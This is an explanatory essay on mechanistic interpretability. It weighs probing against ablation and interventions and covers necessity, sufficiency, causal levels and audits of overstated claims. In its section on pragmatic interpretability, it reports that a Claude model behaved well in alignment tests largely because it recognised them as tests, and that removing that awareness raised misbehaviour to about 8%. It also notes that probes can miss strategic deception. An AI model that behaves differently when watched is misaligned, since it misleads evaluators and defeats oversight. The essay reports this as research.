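# Structure found inside a neural network and structure the network uses: what ablation tests and baselines can show

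## What it means to find a structure and what it means to use one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes down the rules that the finished program follows. Researchers who want to know how it works have to record its internal activity and look for patterns. They find many, such as a unit that responds to one kind of object, or a layer from which they can read off the grammar of a sentence. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Its recurring difficulty is that a network can contain a pattern that has no effect on the network's behaviour.

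In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a network's computation as a recursion. The input x is a⁽⁰⁾, each layer l applies its own function to the previous layer's output, so that a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last result is the network's output. The numbers a⁽ˡ⁾ are the layer's activations for that input. A component is any part of this chain that a researcher can remove on its own. It can be a whole layer, a single unit (one of the numbers in a layer, also known as a neuron), or a direction. A direction is a fixed weighting of many units, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs.

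Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, make it easy to remove one component's contribution because their layers add to earlier activations instead of overwriting them. Attention heads move information between word positions, multilayer perceptrons transform the information at a single position, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the total at any depth equals the encoded input plus everything the components have added so far. A researcher can therefore remove one term from that sum and let the rest of the network run on what remains.

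The loss is a number that measures how badly the network did on one example. For a model that predicts words, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which is called the training objective.

Researchers report several kinds of pattern. The most common is decodability. A researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the property is decodable from that layer. Other reports concern single units that respond to one class of input and hardly at all to anything else. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to directions in activation space. One popular tool,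 the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called sparse features, often have a recognisable meaning. Sometimes the pattern is geometric, with the activations for related inputs lying along a curve or surface. Some attention heads also specialise. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head attends to the token after the earlier B and raises the probability of C.

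### Three claims about one direction

A language model might have a direction in one of its layers that tracks part of speech, so that the activation along it is high when the current word is a noun and low when it is a verb. Someone who reports this direction might mean that the structure is present, that the network relies on it, or that a particular training objective produced it. Researchers easily conflate these claims in papers, but each needs different evidence.

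A probe can support the claim that a structure is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The probe chose correctly among twelve coarse parts of speech 92.34% of the time, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common one. This shows that the information is there, but its form is less certain, because part of speech goes along with word identity. A probe that recognises the word "table" can learn that "table" is usually a noun. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that grammatical labels can be easy to recover for this reason even where they add nothing to what word identity already explains. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) addresses this problem by testing the probe on words that were absent from its training set.

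That precaution strengthens the evidence that the direction is present, but it does not show that the network relies on it, because later layers may never read it. Barez and colleagues mention information "left over" from earlier processing, which a probe will find as readily as anything else. Joshi and colleagues distinguish decodability from the change in output when someone alters the decoded property, and measuring the first does not give the second. *Transparency at the Source* nevertheless concludes from its probing result that representing part of speech is a prerequisite for competent performance. This may well be true, but a probe's accuracy cannot establish it.

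Elazar and colleagues ran the further test. They removed from BERT's final layer every direction from which a linear probe could still predict part of speech, then had the model predict words from what was left. There were 264 such directions, so the single direction in the running example is a simplification. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.12% to 61.92%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, so most of the damage came from losing those specific directions. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for guessing, but removing that information did not harm word prediction.

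Even if the direction is present and BERT relies on it, neither the probe nor the removal shows that BERT acquired it *because* predicting hidden words requires grammar. Both tests examine one finished network, while the claim is about how the network would have turned out under different training. A network with random weights still passes word identity forward in scrambled form, so a probe may find part of speech there too. A network trained on a different objective might also develop the same direction. Barez and colleagues describe this problem for fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a general model into, for example, an assistant. A feature found in the fine-tuned model may have existed before fine-tuning. One remedy they describe is to train a sparse autoencoder in stages, covering both the old and new models and both the old and new data, and to attribute to fine-tuning only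 the features that appear when the new model processes the new data.

Even if training produced a structure, the network may not use it, because training can leave by-products that no later computation uses. A network can also come to depend on structure that came from its architecture or input rather than from training.

### Removing a component and measuring the effect

An ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The weights stay the same, and all downstream computation uses the new value. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a random input. Activation patching differs from ablation because it uses the activation from another input that the researcher chooses. The simplest way to ablate a direction is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it. If the activation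 is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4).

The ablation effect is the resulting change in average loss:

ΔL = E[loss with the component replaced] − E[loss of the intact network]

E stands for an average over pairs of inputs and correct answers, with the same pairs in both terms. The researcher picks the distribution that the pairs come from, which could be ordinary web text or only sentences of one grammatical type. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call such a distribution a subtask. If the replacement value is random, E also averages over its draws.

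The choice of inputs can determine whether an ablation shows an effect. Suppose ablating the part-of-speech direction raises the average loss on web text from 3.0 to 3.2, so ΔL is 0.2. The loss may have risen by 0.2 on every word, which means the model now gives each correct word about 18% less probability than before. Or it may have risen by 2 on one word in ten, cutting the probability of the correct word to about a seventh of what it was, and stayed the same on the rest. These are very different findings about what the direction does, but ΔL on web text is 0.2 in both cases. Averaging over only the affected words would give 0.2 in the first case and 2 in the second.

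The loss can be measured against different targets. Li and Janson score the ablated network against the intact network's own predictions. Under the usual choice of loss, this makes the second term zero, and every departure from the original predictions counts as damage. They note that scoring against the correct answers is a common alternative. ΔL can then be negative, because a network can get better at its task when it loses a part. For example, removing the information about where phrases start from BERT raised its word prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.00% to 94.21%, though a gain in accuracy does not necessarily mean a lower loss.

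### Necessary, sufficient, and for which inputs

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the component is all that remains. How badly it has to fail varies between authors. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) counts a set of attention heads as necessary if ablating them lowers performance, whereas *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) requires that ablation remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues avoid the threshold by making both notions a matter of degree. With a performance score where higher is better, averaged over a stated set of inputs:

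Necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated ÷ score of the intact network)

Sufficiency = score with everything else ablated ÷ score of the intact network

For word prediction in BERT, the necessity of part of speech is 1 − 61.92/94.12, or 0.34, compared with 0.05 for an equal number of random directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict in these tests, which is why its accuracy starts so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, and repeated the procedure, accuracy fell from 56.98% to 33.28%, giving a necessity of 0.42. Only the inputs had changed, so a statement that part of speech "is necessary" for word prediction is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

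Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. If two heads compute the same thing and either one is enough, each is sufficient for that step and neither is necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* points out that such a backup may influence the behaviour only after the main circuit has been removed. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. An induction head, for example, needs an earlier head that marks each position with the word before it. In a two-layer model, the two heads together are sufficient, but the induction head alone is not. For larger groups of components, sufficiency and necessity scores rarely reach their extremes. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

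Neuroscientists have had the same problem. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had found unnecessary for retrieving memories. Yet activating it is sufficient to bring a memory back, which an experimenter who relied on those studies alone could have missed. The studies showed only that the region is dispensable under the conditions they tested.

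### Where the word comes from

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats ablation in a network as the direct counterpart of lesion studies in brain research. The French physician Pierre Flourens did such studies in the nineteenth century, removing parts of animals' brains and observing what the animals could no longer do. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, they lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and movement and judgement without the cerebrum.

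Franz Joseph Gall, who believed that different mental faculties had their own organs in the brain, was an early critic of ablation. He asked how anyone could cut out one part without disturbing its neighbours, and he denied that losing a function after an injury shows the missing part to be *solely* responsible for it. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* records both objections. The first largely disappears in a neural network, where a researcher can alter exactly one number and run the same input with and without the change. The second still applies, because changing one component affects everything downstream of it, and a drop in performance may reflect disruption there as much as the loss of what the component contributed.

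The computer scientist Allen Newell applied the term "ablation" to engineered systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), he saw that builders of systems with many modules often could not say what each module contributed, and that removing modules was a practical way to find out.

Machine-learning papers have since given the word "ablation" another sense. Their "ablation study" usually removes a design choice, such as a layer type or a term in the loss, trains the network again without it, and compares the results to justify the design. This shows whether a network can do without the part if it never had it, but not whether a network trained with the part depends on it. The two kinds of test gave different results for DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs. Its designers reported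 that leaving out the encoder (the stage that processes the image features) before training lowered average precision by 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues took the trained network and set half the encoder's attention input weights to zero, averaging over 100 random selections. The score for placing boxes fell by 39 points and the score for naming objects by 29. The measures differ, so the sizes of the drops are not strictly comparable, but the ranking of the parts also changed. The designers' results had led Hütten and colleagues to expect the decoder's attention to be the most sensitive part, but the encoder's was. Presumably a network trained without an encoder learns another way to do the job, while one that loses part of its encoder after training has no chance to. From here on, ablation means removing part of a network that has already been trained.

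Researchers broadly accept these distinctions but disagree about what a given finding proves. Some think a structure can be evidence of mechanism by itself if it is orderly enough and fits the task closely enough. Others require evidence that intervening on a structure changes what the network does before they accept that the network uses it. Some withhold judgement on either kind of result until the same analysis gives a different result on a comparison network, such as one with random weights.

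## The view that structure is itself evidence of mechanism

Researchers who hold this view argue from the most likely explanation. If a network contains an elaborate structure well suited to the network's task, they think the network probably computes with it, even if nobody has removed the structure to check. Few researchers would say that a network uses everything a probe can find.

### Structures that seem too apt to be accidents

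Older programs for analysing language worked in stages. They labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammar of the sentence, then who did what to whom, and finally which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for these stages in the 24 layers of BERT's larger version. For each kind of label they trained a series of probes. The first saw only layer 0, which represents each word without its context, and each later probe saw one more layer. The gain from adding layer l is

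Δ(l) = score using layers 0 to l − score using layers 0 to l−1

The average layer, weighted by these gains, is Σ l·Δ(l) ÷ Σ Δ(l), and it shows roughly where the label becomes available. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the average is (6 + 6 + 3) ÷ 10, or 1.5. The averages rose in the traditional order of the labels, from part of speech through grammar and semantic roles to coreference.

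This order is hard to attribute to chance, but it may not come from a pipeline. The later labels depend on more of the sentence, so they might become decodable later in any network that gathers context gradually, whether or not it uses the earlier labels to compute them. The order also holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, and switched to a sports team only after the semantic role had become clear. Tenney and colleagues themselves cautioned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used".

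Other structures match features of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 language models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. For the largest model, the predictions on new places had an R² of 0.91, meaning they accounted for 91% of the variation in the true values, and they formed a recognisable map of the world. R² was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) similarly concludes from more recent evidence that embeddings "encode grounded information about the real world".

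A map of the world inside a network does not arise by chance, but it may come from the text without the network having any use for it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can happen in word embeddings, simple models that give each word a fixed list of numbers based only on which words occur near each other. Such a model in effect starts from a table of how much more often than chance each pair of words occurs together. It then places each word along the table's main axes of variation (its leading eigenvectors), scaling each axis by the square root of its eigenvalue.

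How often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a loop. As a small example, suppose a co-occurrence table for the four seasons has 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Leaving aside the component that all four share, the two largest eigenvalues are both 0.8. The corresponding coordinates are (0.63, 0) for spring, (0, 0.63) for summer, (−0.63, 0) for autumn and (0, −0.63) for winter, which are evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. Similar reasoning yields timelines and maps, and the predicted shapes match those in large language models. The months kept their arrangement even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two of them, because many other words also follow the seasons. A model could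 inherit the circle from the text and still use it to work out which month comes five months after November.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how closely word embeddings could reproduce the Llama-2 result. Averaging the embeddings of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Embeddings for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the same places. Llama-2 was still far more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for world and US places, but that the probes recover 63–77% of the remaining headroom above that baseline. Llama-2 clearly has geographical information that the names lack, but the high R² is a poor guide to how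 much.

The case is stronger when both the connections and the activations fit the proposed mechanism. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven lines of evidence that certain units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves at particular angles. Images that they optimised to excite a unit contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited it most. The units responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit gradually stopped responding and the unit for the next angle took over. The incoming weights excite a unit when simpler curve detectors in the previous layer line up along its curve, and the outgoing weights lead to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original.

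Six of these seven concern what makes the unit respond. Only the outgoing weights concern how the unit is used. They show that the next layer takes input from it, which no probe can show, but not how far the classifier's final answer depends on curves. Olah and colleagues also gave a way to check the account: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

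### Would training keep a structure that does nothing?

A network has a limited number of units and weights, and training favours whatever reduces the loss. The capacity argument is that useful structure should therefore replace elaborate structure that does nothing. InceptionV1 offers some support for the idea that space is scarce. It has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network use fewer units, "conserving them for more important tasks".

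Let b be the amount by which a structure lowers the loss, and c the further reduction that the network could get by putting the same capacity to another use. Roughly speaking, training should keep the structure only if b is at least c. So if a structure survives training and c is above zero, b must be above zero and the structure is useful. But if c is zero, the structure can survive with b = 0. The argument therefore needs the premise that unused structure takes up capacity the network could use to lower the loss. Superposition makes this doubtful. A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so c may be almost zero for one more rarely active feature.

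Much of the structure found in a network is already present in its input. Tenney and colleagues found that 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, since part of speech correlates with word identity. Much of the world map is also present before the first layer. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings over each place name, before any layer had processed them, R² was already 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

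The architecture can also preserve structure without using any capacity, as it does even in a network with random weights. Transformer layers add to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later layer uses capacity to cancel it.

A structure may also be a by-product of a correlated feature that the network needs. For example, tracking which country a place is in would help Llama-2 predict the language, the currency and the names of nearby towns. A probe could then create a map that the model itself doesn't compute, by multiplying each country feature by that country's latitude and adding up the results.

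Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. Their error score, which is 0.5 for random guessing, rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the largest model. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong place, which they took as weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own. Barenholtz found that guessing the average position of places in the same country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than the probe's R² on Llama-2. Removing everything linearly predictable from the country reduced the probe's R² to 0.01 or less. A new probe could still put places within a country in partly the right order, with correlations of about 0.5. So the model has some finer geography, but it contributes little to the original probe's R².

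The capacity argument is stronger for structure that the network had to build. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in Llama-2 whose activations track location or date. Unlike a probe, these units were never trained on the coordinates. They called this "very strong evidence that the model has learned and makes use of" space and time. They also tested some of the units by setting them to zero. In a passage about Mount Etna, zeroing one "space" unit raised the loss on the word "Europe" by 1.97, which cut the word's probability to about a seventh of its original value. This is good evidence that the model uses the unit, but weaker evidence that it uses the unit as a coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark listed only the ten worst-hit passages for each unit, and for one "time" unit most of the affected words were the beginnings of song and album titles.

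### Probing with a causal model of the training data

If text can supply a structure and a probe can assemble it, a raw probing score needs some correction. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, proposed one based on a structural causal model, which specifies how variables depend on one another. They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each text gave the starting grid, the final grid and the actions, but not the grids in between. The causal model includes these hidden grids because each action turns one into the next. Jin and Rinard wanted to know whether the language model had learned to represent them.

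A probe could score well by learning to run the program itself, using activations that merely record its text. To control for this, Jin and Rinard invented a second set of rules, M′, that exchanges the meanings of the actions, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left. They trained one probe to predict the robot's hidden states under the true rules M, and another to predict them under M′ from the same activations. Write acc(A, B) for a probe's accuracy when the language model learned from texts made under rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. If the activations held only the text, both sets of labels should be equally hard to predict. The measured difference is

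D = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

The causal effect of the training data is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), and measuring it would mean training a second language model on the altered world. Jin and Rinard avoid training that second model by requiring that acc(M, M′) be at least acc(M′, M). The causal effect is then at least D, so it must be positive if D is. A second condition, that acc(M′, M′) be at least acc(M, M), gives the same guarantee with the two worlds exchanged. They argue that both conditions hold by symmetry, since M′ only relabels the actions.

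The correction made a large difference. For hidden states after six to ten actions, which the model had seen as final grids in training, a probe with one hidden layer scored about 48%, and D was about 12 points. For shorter and longer programs, the raw score rose to about 52%, but D was only about 4 points. Most of the raw accuracy was therefore also available under the wrong rules, and the language model contributed less where the raw score was higher.

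A positive D supports the claim that the rules behind the text led the model to represent the hidden states. It doesn't show whether the model uses that representation to choose the next action, because Jin and Rinard never altered an activation. The method also needs a plausible alternative world, which is easy to invent for a robot on a grid but very hard for English. Jin and Rinard illustrate the difficulty by asking what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

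### Finding something to test

Even someone who trusts only interventions has to begin with description, because a structure has to be found before it can be ablated. Elazar and colleagues could remove part of speech from BERT only because they had used probes to find which directions to remove. Olah and colleagues compare their work to early microscopy, which made little progress for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings, including the first picture of a cell. They write that "the discovery of cells was a qualitative research result", though it still changed science.

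Sparse autoencoders are a modern instrument of this kind. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the language model's activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, c lists how active each feature is, and α sets how strongly training discourages having many features active at once. The formula does not include what the language model does next. To test whether the features were recognisable, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each one from passages that activated it, then predict its activation on other passages from the description alone. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. On average the features scored well above random directions in the early layers, but their advantage over other methods shrank with depth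 and almost vanished in the last layer.

These scores are descriptive, but Cunningham and colleagues also tested features by intervening on them. One feature was active only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". They knew from the description which feature to remove and what effect to expect. This is a good argument for describing a network before testing it, but it is not evidence that the network uses features that haven't been tested.

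### When presence is enough

For some purposes, it may not matter whether the network uses a structure. For example, a probe that warns an operator about harmful requests only has to identify them correctly. This view has become more prominent with the turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge methods by their results on practical tasks. The paper lists "cheap and effective monitors via probes" among the uses for the team's skills.

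The team's main example goes beyond monitoring to intervention. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very partial understanding of what was happening inside the model. The pragmatic position is thus quite different from the older belief that structure reveals mechanism, because its proponents have mostly stopped looking for the mechanism.

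Monitoring requires less of a representation than control does. Joshi and colleagues note that sorting inputs into two classes requires only that the classes stay linearly separable, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual elements that carry it. But a monitor must also work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Google DeepMind's team expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to do better than ordinary probes in new conditions, but they mostly did not. The team also warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

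Joshi and colleagues object that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. It therefore matters whether the network uses the structure a probe finds. A probe may be detecting a by-product that happens to accompany the behaviour, and if the behaviour does not depend on that by-product, the behaviour can change while the probe's output stays the same.

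## The view that only an intervention can show use

Some researchers accept that a network uses a structure only after someone has changed the structure and seen the output change. In *The Hittite problem*, a blog post on methods for studying language models, Arora gives the usual reason: a successful probe shows only that a model could use some information.

### Two networks with the same activations

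The argument for this view starts with a descriptive measure of a layer, such as a probe's accuracy, which is a function D(h, c) of the layer's recorded activations h and some labels c. The network's output is g(h), where g is the computation done by the later layers. Whether the network uses some part of h depends on g, but D does not depend on g. So if two networks have the same h on every input but a different g, D is the same for both, even if one network uses that part and the other ignores it.

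Two networks can have identical activations but use different units. Suppose the input x is −1 or +1, equally often, and the task is to output x. Networks A and B each have one layer of two units, and both units equal x. Network A outputs the value of unit 1, and network B outputs the value of unit 2.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (unit 1, unit 2) | (x, x) | (x, x) |
| Output | x | x |
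| Squared error, intact | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, unit 1 set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error, unit 2 set to zero | 0 | 1 |

Every probe, plot or correlation computed on this layer gives the same result for A and B, because their activations match on every possible input. Their outputs match too, so neither collecting more data nor recording the outputs would distinguish them. Ablating unit 1 would, because A depends entirely on that unit and B does not depend on it at all.

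Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the last number, and a third holds the sum of all three. The network copies its output from the third unit, and the output weights on the other two are zero. A probe would still read the values in those two units perfectly, which would support the plausible but false explanation that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the last.

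The same paper describes a form of activation patching, called an interchange intervention, that would expose the mistake. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but sets the supposed running-sum unit to 9, its value on 4, 5, 6. If the guess were right, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6.

The proof shows that no description of a layer's activations can guarantee that the network uses the structure described, though such descriptions could still be evidence of use. Someone who thinks that networks *usually* use their elaborate structures could accept the whole proof, but would have to support "usually" by counting cases.

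### Why not read the weights?

Anyone who inspects the weights can tell A and B apart, because A's output weights are (1, 0) and B's are (0, 1). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a much more general version of the two-network argument in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, but they allow that someone who knows a system's mechanisms can read causal facts off them or simulate them. That is rarely possible in medicine or economics, but Geiger and colleagues point out that neural networks are "completely closed and controlled systems". The proof therefore applies to descriptions of activations, but not to a descriptive analysis that includes all the later weights.

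Reading the weights works well when the output is a weighted sum of the units:

output = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Setting unit i to zero changes this output by exactly −wᵢhᵢ. If the intact network makes no errors, the average squared error rises by wᵢ² times the average of hᵢ². For unit 1, the increase is 1 × 1 = 1 in network A and 0 × 1 = 0 in network B. The ablation gave the same numbers, but this calculation doesn't require running either network.

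A unit's effect is harder to judge from its weight when a nonlinear step follows. A common kind of unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂), which passes on the sum if it is positive and gives zero otherwise. Suppose h₁ is 1. If h₂ is also 1, the result is 2, and removing h₁ lowers it to 1. If h₂ is −3, the result is zero with or without h₁. The weight on h₁ is the same in both cases, but the effect of h₁ depends on the value of h₂, which depends on the input.

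In a deep network, these conditions accumulate. If every layer has 1,000 units and each unit feeds all those in the next layer, a unit with three layers between it and the output has a billion routes to any one output number. Different routes carry a signal for different inputs. In transformers, attention heads also compute for each input how much information to move between word positions, so those proportions are not stored in the weights.

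Calculating every later layer from a changed activation is itself an ablation, even if a researcher does it by hand. In practice, the alternative to intervening is to infer use from the weights with a shortcut that may not hold. Some shortcuts do hold. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero is unused, however deep the network.

Stanford AI Lab calls it "something of a paradox" that deep networks are deterministic and their workings are fully known, yet stepping through the operations does not tell anyone whether a model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Even the result of changing one hidden value is hard to predict. There are also astronomically many places where a network might store a given quantity, so the lab's researchers use probes to choose which ones to test.

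### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactual. Association concerns which things go together, intervention concerns what happens if someone changes something, and counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

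Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented drug. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. This association makes the drug look good, but if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The association is misleading because doctors mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. At the counterfactual level, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No trial can measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients.

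They prove that, for almost every causal system, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the levels above. Networks A and B are a small example because they have identical associations but intervening on them has different effects.

Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to language models. In one of their examples, a linear probe on layer 12 sorts texts into positive and negative sentiment with 92% accuracy. This is evidence of association, so it justifies saying that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment.

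Suppose a researcher then removes the direction the probe found, and the model classifies fewer film reviews as positive. This is evidence from intervention, which Joshi and colleagues write as a comparison between p(y) and p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value the experimenter set. This supports the claim that removing this direction changes how the model classifies reviews like these. Several explanations may fit the same interventions, so the result does not justify calling the direction *the* sentiment mechanism.

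A counterfactual claim is about a single run, for example that the model classified a review as positive but would have classified it as negative if the activation had been different. Average effects can hide such changes. If an ablation switches 10 out of 100 verdicts from positive to negative and another 10 from negative to positive, the share of positive verdicts stays the same even though 20 verdicts changed.

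Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims about language models are unverifiable at present, because they require a model of everything that stays fixed while one thing changes. This seems too strict where the claim is about activations. A doctor cannot rerun a patient, but a researcher can rerun a network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the reason: an input and an intervention together determine every other value in the network. In its example, a small network that evaluates a logical expression outputs −1.2, meaning "false", when one hidden unit is at −0.34. With that unit set to 1.34 and the same input, the output is 0.48, meaning "true". Nothing about that run remains unknown. (If a model picks its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random draws.)

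The warning is more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts. The condition "if the model had taken this review to be negative" does not specify the activations, and different choices of activations could give different answers.

### Whether the evidence settles the question

An experiment at the right level can still fail to answer the question. Joshi and colleagues explain why using two terms from statistics. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. For "does the network rely on unit 1?", a reasonable estimand is ΔL for setting unit 1 to zero, averaged over a stated set of inputs. An estimand is identifiable from some evidence if it has the same value in every network that fits the evidence.

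In the two-network example, ΔL for unit 1 is 1 in A and 0 in B. Both networks fit every recording of activations and outputs, so ΔL is not identifiable from recordings, but the ablation measures it directly. A probe's accuracy is identifiable from recordings and labels alone, so probing is a valid way to measure it. The problem arises when a researcher measures one of these estimands and reports it as the other.

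### How often the wording outruns the evidence

To find out how common this is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight, read each paper, copied out its claims and gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. The main rules were as follows.

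| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probing, recording activations | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering | "mediates", "causally affects" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

A claim had a gap if its wording ranked above its method. One claim rested on conceptual analysis, so it had no method to rank. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. In 76 of them the wording was one level too high, typically because the authors had patched some components and written about "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two levels too high, as when a paper describes a probing result as "the model encodes". The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

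Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They measured how strongly a reader might take a sentence, not what its writers meant or whether it was true. They ignored hedging when assigning levels, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". In 12 cases the gap came only from a word like "the" or a conventional verb, and treating those cases as harmless lowers the rate to 47.0%. They therefore give a range of 47% to 54%.

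Even that range is probably too narrow. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, later classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their classifications gave gap rates from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Opus 4.5 at 41.9%. All seven assigned the wording the same level for only about a third of the claims.

The audit's results also depend heavily on how it classifies a few words. Its rules put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" at the level of association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore makes the largest possible overstatement under the audit's rules and none under the checklist. The audit's rules also class "necessary" as too strong for an ablation, although the necessity score that Barez and colleagues define is an average that an ablation measures directly. The audit is good evidence that the field has no settled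 vocabulary for causal claims, but weaker evidence of how often anyone is misled.

Joshi and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they say that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had "minimal effect" on word prediction. Its accuracy at that task fell by about a third.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers they had chosen for a section stating the assumptions under which the paper's experiments would support its causal claims. None had one, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders for that set worked from abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal whether such a section exists. Lin and Liu present both samples as support for a position, not as estimates of how common the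 problem is.

### What an intervention leaves open

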